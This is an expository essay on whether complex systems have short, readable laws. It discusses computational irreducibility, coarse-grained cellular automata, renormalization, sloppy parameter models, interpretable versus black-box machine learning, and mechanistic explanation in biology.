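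They then added large blocks that become all 1s or all 0s depending on the colour of one cell in the automaton. The magnetization of the whole grid, the share of spins equal to 1, therefore depends on how common black cells are over the automaton's entire history. If the automaton can carry out any computation, no method can always work out that frequency, and so the magnetization, even from a complete description of the repeating block.

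In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a similar result for the spectral gap, a property central to quantum physics. It is the energy difference between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and some phase changes happen when it shrinks to zero. They constructed models that have a gap or not depending on whether a given computer program ever stops, so no method can determine for every model whether it has a gap.

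*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives a procedure for infinite systems that computes decreasing upper bounds on the gap, which converge to its true value. But no general procedure can compute lower bounds that converge to it, or determine how quickly the upper bounds converge. A physicist who has shown that the gap is below 0.01 may therefore never learn whether it is zero.

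All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no single method handles every conceivable material, and the materials in the proofs are artificial ones with a computer built into their interactions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many periodic Ising systems are soluble. In fact, the most familiar one has a compact law for the very property that they proved undecidable in general. If every neighbouring pair of spins on a square grid attracts with the same strength $J$, and there is no outside magnetic field, then below a critical temperature the magnetization is

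$$M = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sinh^4(2J/kT)}\right)^{1/8},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the two spin directions count as $+1$ and $-1$. The physicist Chen-Ning Yang published a derivation in 1952.

The theorems also rely on infinite systems. For a finite piece of material, a computer could in principle check every arrangement of the spins, but this is impractical even for a 10 by 10 grid, which has about $10^{30}$ arrangements. Gu and colleagues suggest that physicists may have found no exact formula for the three-dimensional Ising magnet because none exists. That may be right, but their theorem does not show it, and a good approximate formula might still exist.

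*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) constructs a system for which it is also undecidable which large-scale properties will matter, even though all the candidate descriptions can be written down beforehand. This is another worst-case result, and it does not rule out useful large-scale descriptions of ordinary systems.

### Coarse descriptions of complex automata

The main reply to Wolfram is that scientists rarely want every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for automata that are hard to predict cell by cell but easy to predict at a coarser scale. Their method replaces each block of $N$ cells with one coarse cell and so discards information (it is a simple form of what physicists call renormalization). They accepted a coarse rule only if two procedures always gave the same result.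 One is to run the original rule for $N$ steps and then coarsen the row. The other is to coarsen the row first and run the coarse rule once:

$$P(f^{N}(a)) = g(P(a)) \quad \text{for every starting row } a,$$

where $f$ is the original rule, $g$ is the coarse rule and $P$ is the coarsening.

One of their examples is Rule 146, whose patterns look random. It makes a cell black only beneath 001, 100 or 111. Each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black. Checking the combinations shows that three black cells in a row can appear only beneath five black cells in a row. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine, filling the block and its two neighbours. So a coarse cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black three steps earlier. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest automata, in which a long black stretch loses one cell from each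 end at every step.

That is a true, compact law about a system that looks random, but it gives no information about the irregular patterns of smaller structures that made Rule 146 look complex. In a random starting row, the chance that nine given cells are all black is 1 in 512, so the law correctly predicts that almost the whole picture is white after one coarse step.

Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), reports valid coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had run out of computing power, because the number of ways to coarsen a block grows extremely fast with its size. Rule 30, the subject of Wolfram's prizes, is still a good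 candidate for a system with no shortcut at any scale.

The high success rate also helps explain why the counting argument is a poor guide to systems like these. Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarsen about a third of the 256 rules using blocks of two cells and two coarse colours. When they picked random rules with four colours, one for each possible two-cell block, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. A large block behaves far more regularly than a random table because its behaviour comes from repeating one short rule. If physical laws are also short and local, large-scale regularities should be much more common than the counting argument suggests. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments suggest, but do not prove, that coarse rules nearly always exist at large enough scales.

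The figure of 240 makes the reply look stronger than it is. Rule 110 is among the successes, and it is the only one of the 256 for which the researchers knew of a proof of undecidability. But its coarse versions are either nearly as complicated as the original, with 63 kinds of block instead of 64, or trivial. The trivial ones show only that certain patterns never appear after the first few steps. The paper's best example is a different universal automaton, with 14 colours, which was coarsened to a rule under which nothing ever changes. That rule predicts that some structures stay where they are, but it gives no information about the result of the computation. So an irreducible system can have simple large-scale behaviour, but that behaviour may not be what anyone wanted to predict.

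A coarse description of a system sometimes keeps the features people care about. Rule 184 is a toy model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. A coarse version with three colours shows stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, which a traffic planner would usually care about more than individual cars.

### What irreducibility means for neural networks

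Wolfram applied his argument to AI in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) and answered the title's question with a firm no. A neural network is itself a computation, so if no computation can predict what a system will do faster than the system does it, no neural network can either.

Wolfram also trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide. Given the top half of a new pattern, the network had to predict the bottom half. It was mostly right where the pattern was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. He trained another network to predict the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and its predictions got worse as the paths became more tangled.

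Wolfram counts the second failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. Another experiment in the same essay shows why this evidence is weak. A small network learned part of a sine curve but failed to continue it, although the sine curve has a very short formula. A network can fail because of an unsuitable design or too little training, even if a shortcut exists. Wolfram himself says that better engineering could improve his results and conceivably change his conclusions.

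A network's success is much stronger evidence. If a network gives accurate answers with far less computing than a step-by-step simulation needs, a shortcut exists for that question at that accuracy. GraphCast's fast weather forecasts are one example.

Wolfram's view allows for such successes. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that people can predict with limited effort, and that science works within them. He thinks networks that predict protein structures have probably found pockets nobody knew about.

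Irreducibility gives no reason to prefer black boxes to readable theories. Suppose that Rule 30's middle column has no shortcut, even an approximate one. Someone with enough time can run the rule, which is exact and readable, while anyone else can only guess, even with a neural network. Insisting on a readable theory loses no accuracy in either case. It loses accuracy only when a shortcut exists but is too long or too strange for people to read, like the table of coin tosses. The counting argument shows that such shortcuts are possible, but only measurements in each field can show how often useful shortcuts are unreadable.

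Wolfram expects many of the regularities a network finds to be unreadable, because nothing guarantees that they will match concepts people already have. He also thinks people might learn new concepts that make some of them readable. No concept would shorten a table of coin tosses, but the right concept can greatly shorten the description of a real regularity. The formula for Rule 22 is short because it counts 1s in a binary number. Someone who didn't know binary numbers would see rows with 1, 3, 2, 6, 2, 6, 4 and 12 black cells, and might reasonably conclude that they followed no simple law.

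## The case that short descriptions exist at the right scale

Counting binary 1s makes Rule 22 predictable, and physics has many similar cases in which a good choice of variables turns an impractically long description into a short one. People who think complex systems usually have compact laws rely on these cases. They argue that most small-scale detail doesn't affect large-scale behaviour, so describing only the large scale takes few variables.

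### Effective theories and renormalization

A glass of water contains about $10^{25}$ molecules, and nobody could list their positions. But an engineer needs only the water's density and viscosity (its resistance to flow) to write down the equations for how it flows. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that this holds for liquids with completely different molecules, as long as the lengths and times of interest are much larger than the size of the molecules and the duration of their vibrations. Such a theory is called an effective theory. It has few variables, holds at one scale and ignores most of the detail below it.

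Sometimes even density and viscosity matter only in combination. The flow patterns around two objects of the same shape match whenever density times speed times size, divided by viscosity, is equal for both. An engineer can therefore study the flow around a submarine by towing a tenth-scale model through the same water at ten times the speed.

Renormalization is a method for finding which details matter at a larger scale. A physicist removes some of the small-scale variables, works out which interactions among the remaining ones would give the same behaviour, and repeats. In the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of spins that each equal $+1$ or $-1$, each step can be done exactly. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of $e^{Kss'}$ over all neighbouring pairs $s, s'$, where $K$ is the coupling strength divided by the temperature. At $K = 1$, neighbouring spins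 are equal 88% of the time.

Because $ss'$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, one can write $e^{Kss'} = \cosh K\,(1 + ss'\tanh K)$, the identity that *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) uses for this problem. Now take a spin $s_2$ that sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$, and add up its two possible values. The terms with a single $s_2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{s_2 = \pm 1} e^{Ks_1s_2}\,e^{Ks_2s_3} = 2\cosh^2 K\,\left(1 + s_1s_3\tanh^2 K\right).$$

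This has the same form as a direct coupling between $s_1$ and $s_3$, with a new strength $K'$ given by

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

Removing every second spin from an Ising chain gives another Ising chain, half as long and with a weaker coupling. Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After those four rounds, only every sixteenth spin is left, and neighbours agree just 50.6% of the time. Each round squares $\tanh K$, which is below 1 at any temperature above absolute zero, so the coupling shrinks toward zero and the chain looks disordered at large enough scales. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) concludes that the chain has no phase transition.

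The chain is an unusually easy case. On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours, and removing a spin creates new couplings among its neighbours, including one that involves all four at once. The next round creates still more. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this growth as a typical problem with removing spins, and notes that an approximation Wilson tried in 1975 to avoid it agreed rather poorly with the known exact results. So a short large-scale law may exist even though the obvious derivation gets longer at every step.

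### Sloppy models

Renormalization works best on systems with a lot of symmetry, such as a regular grid, and a living cell has little. But many models of cells are simple in another way. Only a few combinations of their parameters have much effect on their predictions, and researchers call such models sloppy. *Invariance before structure* (2026) treats the two as separate kinds of compression, with renormalization shortening the description of a system's state and sloppiness shortening the list of parameters.

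The standard test for sloppiness uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily data could distinguish a model from the same model with slightly different parameters. It is a square table with one row and one column per parameter. For measurements $y_i$ with equal errors, the entry for parameters $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ is

$$g_{ab} = \sum_i \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_a}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_b}.$$

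To find the table's entry for two parameters, one multiplies the effect of a small change in one parameter on each prediction by the effect of a small change in the other, then adds up the products over all predictions. The table's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that one can use the data to measure separately. Each eigenvalue shows how strongly the predictions respond to changes in its combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff", and those with small ones are called "sloppy".

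Suppose one measurement gives $a + b$ and another gives $a + 1.01b$. The eigenvalues are about 4.02 and 0.000025. The large one belongs almost exactly to the sum of $a$ and $b$, and the small one to their difference. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the data determine the sum about 400 times more precisely than the difference. Someone can therefore predict a third measurement that also depends on the sum well without knowing either $a$ or $b$.

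In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) used this matrix to study how simple laws arise. In one of their models, particles hop along a row of sites, and seven parameters set the rates of staying put or moving up to three sites either way. After a single hop, all seven are equally easy to measure, so no shorter description would be adequate. After many hops, three combinations matter much more than the rest: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the three constants in the diffusion equation, which physicists have long used for this kind of motion.

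A numerical example shows how the other details of the hops stop mattering over time. Suppose one kind of particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites left or right, with probability 1/7 for each option. Another kind stays put or moves one or three sites left or right, with probability 1/5 for each. The average squared hop is 4 for both kinds. After one hop, a particle two sites from its start must be of the first kind. After 100 hops, both kinds follow almost exactly the same bell curve, with a typical distance of 20 sites from the start.

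Machta and colleagues also studied a 64 by 64 Ising grid with 13 parameters, at the temperature where it is about to become magnetic. When they used every spin as data, all 13 parameters mattered. As they used a sparser and sparser selection of the spins, all but two combinations of parameters steadily lost importance. Those two correspond to the temperature and the magnetic field. This helps explain why the Ising model also describes liquids about to turn into gas, which have no spins. Neither of these models was sloppy at its smallest scale, and they became simple only when the researchers looked at them coarsely.

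Biologists usually study cells at a coarse scale, because a cell's overall behaviour is much easier to measure than its individual reaction rates. One well-known model describes how rat cells respond to two growth factors, EGF and NGF. Researchers fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model predicted the effects of interventions on the cells precisely enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

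Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, tested whether this model was a special case. They examined 17 models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. The models had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in 16 of them the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. But this is a result about models, which may still be wrong about the cell. In most cases, the original modellers had not systematically fitted or measured the parameter values that the test relied on.

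The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of units. Measuring a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them but not the model's predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues reduced this problem by using relative changes in each parameter. Transtrum and colleagues addressed it more fully by measuring how far a model's predictions can move in each direction as its parameters vary. These widths do not depend on units, and they form the same kind of hierarchy, so sloppiness is not just an effect of the units.

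In most sloppy models, the eigenvalues decline steadily with no sharp break between important and unimportant parameter combinations, so there is no single correct number of parameters to keep. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, a hundred times more data makes only two more combinations measurable. Even a very large data set therefore justifies few extra parameters under the description-length rule.

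### Reducing a model from 48 parameters to 12

Even when a model depends on only a few combinations of parameters, finding a shorter model takes more work. The combinations usually mix many parameters, so one can't just delete the sloppy ones. Transtrum and Qiu (2015), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, describe a method that avoids this problem. The set of all predictions a sloppy model can make forms a shape with a few long directions and many very thin ones, which *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) calls a "hyperribbon". The method replaces this shape with one of its edges, much as one might approximate a long thin strip with a line.

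In practice, a computer finds the least important combination and keeps changing it, while adjusting for the curvature of the shape, until some parameters head towards zero or infinity. The modeller then works out what the equations become in that limit. For example, enzyme reactions often run at a rate

$$\frac{k[A]}{K + [A]},$$

where $[A]$ is the concentration of the starting substance. If $k$ and $K$ both become very large while their ratio stays the same, the rate becomes $(k/K)[A]$, which has one parameter instead of two. The modeller refits the shorter model and starts again.

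This procedure cut the rat-cell model from 48 parameters and 29 differential equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The short model could still fit all the data from the original experiments, so simplifying the model lost almost no accuracy on those data. Each new parameter is an explicit combination of old ones (one combines seven), so a biologist can still see which reactions it depends on.

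Other reductions lose some accuracy. The survey *Methods of Model Reduction for Large-Scale Biological Systems* describes a different method that cut a model of how yeast breaks down sugar from 88 parameters to 50, with an average error just under 8%.

These methods also need a detailed model to start from. Transtrum and Qiu's method requires a more or less complete description of the parts, and they estimate that it could handle several hundred parameters. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016) lists artificial neural networks among the models whose prediction shapes have suitable edges. The method could therefore shorten a black-box predictor in principle, but a network like GraphCast is far too large for it.

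### Rudin's argument from many good models

A separate argument for short descriptions comes from statistics and does not depend on scale. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Rudin finds that simple models often predict about as well as neural networks or random forests when the data are in a table whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or income.

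One of Rudin's examples is predicting who will be arrested within two years. Some US courts use a secret commercial score called COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A computer search found a one-sentence rule: predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The comparison is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a legible model, because COMPAS is not the best available black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it.

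Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations. Rudin's group submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest's data.

Readable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Power engineers could read the simple models and point out problems, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. A comparison of models on one fixed data set would not show this benefit.

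Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon effect, which Breiman had used against readable models. She argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, some are probably simple. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest. They prove that a large enough set contains a simple model, as long as every complicated model has a simple one close to it.

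Rudin's argument depends mostly on that last condition, because a set of good models can be enormous without containing a simple one. Take again the table of 1,024 yes-or-no answers filled in by tossing a coin. More than $10^{142}$ tables agree with it on at least 90% of the answers, so the Rashomon set is vast. But the chance that any formula of at most 100 bits produces one of them is less than one in $10^{134}$. The argument works when simple models can approximate the complicated ones, and that depends on the problem.

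Noise strengthens the argument. Suppose that chance reverses 30% of outcomes, so even a perfect rule is wrong 30% of the time. A simpler rule that differs from the perfect one in 5% of cases is then wrong 32% of the time, because chance makes it right in some of the cases where they differ. Without noise, the same simplification would raise the error from zero to 5%. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add that noisier data lead analysts to choose simpler types of model, and that a larger share of the models of those types are good.

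In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that the Rashomon argument may not apply where there is little noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex networks dominate image recognition and language. This seriously limits the argument in the natural sciences. For instance, the same arrangement of atoms always produces the same forces, so the argument gives little reason to expect a simple and accurate formula for those forces.

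Even on tables, the simplest models are often not good enough. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 data sets using a chess-style rating. The leading neural network scored 1,569, and the best version of a linear model scored 919. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a gap of 400 points means the stronger method should win about 91% of the time. By the same formula, this gap of 650 means about 98%. On average, the best method for each data set had an error 31% lower than the linear model's, but only 6% lower than the leading network's. Networks pretrained on many other tables have since moved to the top of the ranking, as *TabAbax* (2026) shows.

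Rudin would reply that linear models are too simple. She recommends additive models, which give each variable its own curve and add up the results, and small, computer-optimised decision trees. Both are much more flexible than linear models, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several variables jointly. In an extreme case, the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two independent facts is true, and each fact is as likely to be true as false. Neither fact alone helps predict the outcome, so adding up their separate effects does no better than guessing.

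How much accuracy a readable model loses varies widely between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven, where a score of 1 means perfect classification. On one, boosted decision trees (a black box) scored 0.716 and logistic regression (a readable model) scored 0.701. On another, the boosted trees scored 0.942, a single decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression 0.476.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared only readable methods, on 216 data sets. Additive models and symbolic regression were usually best at predicting numbers, so anyone measuring the accuracy lost by using readable models for this should try at least those two before concluding that the loss is large. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no questions, as one would expect if there are many good models.

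### Where short descriptions fail

The physical examples depend on a wide gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the question. Machta and colleagues point out that many other sciences have no such gap, so nobody can simplify their models in the same systematic way. Even a fluid lacks this gap when it is turbulent, because swirls of all sizes affect each other. A simulation of turbulence therefore needs extra rules for the swirls too small for its grid (a later section compares equations and networks for this task).

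Averaging also fails when the exact order of the parts matters. Changing one of the 146 amino acids in a chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, causes sickle-cell disease, but it would hardly change a description that recorded only how much of each amino acid the protein contains. History can matter too. The direction in which a bar magnet points depends on the field that last magnetised it, so no law based only on the magnet's present temperature and surroundings can predict it.

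A short model may also answer only the question that its makers had in mind when they shortened it. Transtrum and Qiu reduced the rat-cell model several times, each time keeping fewer of its predictions:

| Predictions to preserve | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| All the proteins in the model | 18 |
| The proteins measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| The response of one key protein, ERK, to both growth factors | 6 |
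| The response of ERK to EGF alone | 4 |

A single parameter could describe the last response, but only roughly. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (2022) also reduced the original model to four parameters, while exactly preserving the behaviour of the two growth factors and their receptors. This reduced model does not predict ERK, so the two four-parameter models of the same cell cannot replace each other.

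A short model may also hold only under limited conditions. Engineers often simplify models of solid structures and fluids by approximating them near one state, without knowing in advance how far from that state the approximation will work. In *Globalizing manifold-based reduced models for equations and data*, Kaszás and Haller (2025) extended the range considerably by replacing polynomials with ratios of polynomials. Their models then covered large oscillations and even some chaotic motion.

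Finally, two different systems can share the same short law. When EGF reaches a rat cell, ERK activity rises and then falls back, although the EGF is still there. Transtrum and Qiu show that two kinds of circuit can produce this pattern. In one, the output switches on its own inhibitor, and in the other, the incoming signal switches the inhibitor on. With four parameters each, the two circuits fit the same response equally well, so measuring the response cannot show which one a cell has. A drug that stopped the output from switching on the inhibitor would keep ERK activity from falling back in the first circuit but have no effect in the second.

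## The case for mechanisms as understanding without equations

The two rat-cell circuits fit the same curve equally well, so a biologist would tell them apart by finding out which molecule switches on the inhibitor. Many philosophers of biology think understanding a living thing consists largely of this kind of knowledge. They think people who expect short equations in biology are applying a standard from physics that most of biology doesn't need to meet.

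### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. They think universal laws have few if any uses in molecular biology and neurobiology. For example, Ohm's law helps describe currents in nerves, but no law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA.

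A mechanism can give exact predictions without an equation. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene's DNA into RNA, then reads the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid for each triplet. The table that pairs triplets with amino acids has 64 entries, three of which mean "stop". If the triplet GAG becomes GTG at one place in the haemoglobin gene, the table gives valine instead of glutamic acid, the change that causes sickle-cell disease. A biologist could write the whole procedure as a short program.

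A mechanism can also be easy to understand but wrong. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each amino acid drops into the hole it fits. This would have explained the order of the amino acids. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where it makes proteins, and this RNA turned out to be very similar in species with very different DNA, so its holes could hardly account for the differences between their proteins. Machamer and colleagues accept that the false theory of holes made protein synthesis intelligible, so a legible mechanism needs testing as much as an equation does.

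In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists find mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, their account relied on reverse engineering, in which scientists divide a system into operations and locate the part that performs each one. Craver later added a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. Sodium channels in a nerve pass this test because blocking them stops the impulse and triggering an impulse opens them.

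In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that accounts like these don't settle how to divide a system into parts or how much detail to include. A poor choice of parts can also satisfy the definition.

### The nerve impulse

The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in 1952, when nobody knew how ions got through a nerve cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse it briefly becomes positive, then returns. Hodgkin and Huxley worked on a nerve fibre from a squid, which is thick enough to take a wire. They held the voltage at a series of fixed values, measured the current at each, and separated the part carried by sodium from the part carried by potassium. Their main equation adds up the currents:

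$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L).$$

Here $V$ is the voltage, $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and $I$ is any current the experimenter adds. Each $g$ is the maximum conductance, or ease of flow, for one kind of current ($L$ stands for a small leak), and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1, and each changes with the voltage according to its own equation.

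A rise in voltage quickly raises $m$, which lets in sodium, which raises the voltage further. Because $m$ is cubed, an increase from 0.05 to 0.9 multiplies the sodium flow by more than 5,000. More slowly, $h$ falls and shuts off the sodium, while $n$ rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back. Hodgkin and Huxley then used the equations to calculate the speed of an impulse along the fibre, which they had not fitted. They calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2.

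The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on AI in brain research, treats the Hodgkin-Huxley equations as a case where prediction and understanding came together, because the theory is compact enough for a person to hold in their head. That is true of the explanation involving sodium and potassium, but not of the numbers, which Huxley spent weeks calculating on a hand-cranked machine.

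Hodgkin and Huxley imagined charged particles that had to be in the right position to let ions through. If four independent particles must all be in place, and each is there with probability $n$, the chance that ions can pass is $n^4$. But they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", and that quite different equations could have fitted the data as well. They also noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium data better, but they judged the improvement not worth the extra complication.

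Over the following decades, biologists found that the ions pass through channels, proteins that form pores in the membrane. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in 1976, and Shosaku Numa's group worked out the amino-acid sequence of a sodium channel in 1984. The potassium channel does have four matching subunits. The equations correspond less closely to the sodium channel, because they treat $m$ and $h$ as independent, while the process that shuts the channel depends on whether it has opened.

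Machamer and colleagues describe step by step how the sodium channel works. The spreading change in voltage repels a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein that carries positive charges. The corkscrew turns and opens the pore, hairpin-shaped parts move into it, and their charges let sodium through more readily than other ions. Later structures of the channel changed some details of this account (the hairpins are in the pore all along), but the charged corkscrew is still part of it.

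Knowing the channel let biologists predict the effects of changes that the equations don't represent. Removing positive charges from the corkscrew should make the channel respond less sharply to voltage, and cutting the loop that plugs the pore should keep the channel from shutting properly. Walter Stühmer, Numa and colleagues made both changes in 1989 and observed both effects. The equations could predict that an impulse fails without sodium current, but not which molecule a drug should bind to. Different nerves also use different sodium channels, and suzetrigine, a painkiller that US regulators approved in January 2025, blocks one that occurs mainly in pain-sensing nerves.

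Little of this improved predictions of the impulse's shape. The equations already predicted it well, and modellers still use them. Finding the channels mainly let biologists answer more questions.

### The dispute over mathematical models

David Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism behind it. At least some of the model's variables must correspond to parts or activities of that mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts or activities. The model can leave out details, but a formula that only fits the behaviour describes it without explaining it.

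One of their targets was a model of finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up will suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985 with a single variable, the lag $\phi$ between the fingers' cycles:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

Parallel movement is $\phi = \pi$ and mirror movement is $\phi = 0$. Near $\pi$, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate $4b - a$, so parallel movement is stable only while $4b$ is greater than $a$. Moving faster lowers $b$ relative to $a$ until the fingers switch to mirror movement. The formula also implies that the fingers take longer to recover from a nudge as the switch approaches, and later experiments confirmed this. However, none of the formula's terms represents a nerve or a muscle.

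Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had defended such models as explanations because they support predictions about what would happen under other conditions. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice went further in 2014, arguing that some models explain by showing why the parts don't matter. Renormalization, for example, shows why magnets and fluids behave alike. Marc Lange added cases where the mathematics alone explains the result. A mother cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children by any mechanism, because 23 is not divisible by three.

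Much of this dispute is about what "explain" means, and the two sides are often answering different questions. Explaining why many unlike systems switch in the same way requires the formula, while predicting what will happen if a surgeon cuts a particular nerve requires knowing the parts. The finger model matters for accuracy because it contains no mechanism, yet it made a new prediction that turned out to be correct.

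### How far mechanisms predict

A diagram of the parts often leaves the outcome open. In the fruit fly's daily clock, a protein builds up and shuts off its own gene, its level falls, and the gene starts again. Suppose that $x$ is how far the protein is from its average level, and that the cell corrects the difference at a rate $k$ after a delay $\tau$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

The swings die out if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, about 1.57, and grow if it is above. With $k$ at 0.25 per hour, a four-hour delay makes them die out, and an eight-hour delay makes them grow until something else limits them. The diagram is the same in both cases. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen therefore argue that biologists need the diagram to identify the parts and the equations to work out how the parts behave together.

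The cancer biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar complaint in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists buying many identical radios, sorting the components by colour and shape, and removing them one at a time to see what broke. They would find the wire to the antenna and call it very important, but they could not repair a radio whose components were all present and badly tuned. An engineer could, because a circuit diagram gives the value of each component and follows exact rules. Lazebnik wanted biologists to have a similarly exact language. A circuit diagram is not a short equation, but a trained person can read it and calculate from it.

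Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something close to Lazebnik's thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 3,510 transistors of a chip used in early home computers while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong, and studied it with common methods from brain research. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but it would be absurd to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each carries out a simple step that the game happens to need. Other methods showed patterns in the chip's activity, but none led to the engineers' explanation, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form units that store and add numbers.

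A readable mechanism certainly existed in this case, because people had designed it, and the data were complete and free of noise. Researchers may therefore fail to find a legible theory of the brain even if there is one. Franklin-Hall's objection also applies, since the transistors are real parts with real effects but mostly the wrong parts for understanding a game.

### Predicting the effects of changing genes

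Cells provide a harder test, with measured results. Researchers turn a gene up or down and record how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A good predictor could replace many of these experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with very simple rules. One test used cells in which other researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the remaining 62 pairs. The simple rule just added the two separate effects:

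$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_0$ is the activity in untreated cells. The values are logarithms, so if one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase.

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule. By definition, the rule cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. About 4% of the measurements showed an interaction. But the networks were no better at finding interactions than a model that always predicted no change.

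For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a linear model or even the average response. The most accurate method was a linear model that used the same kind of measurements from another cell type. So on these tasks in 2025, choosing a legible model meant losing about zero measured accuracy. This is a success for short formulas rather than for mechanisms, because adding two genes' effects doesn't show how either gene acts.

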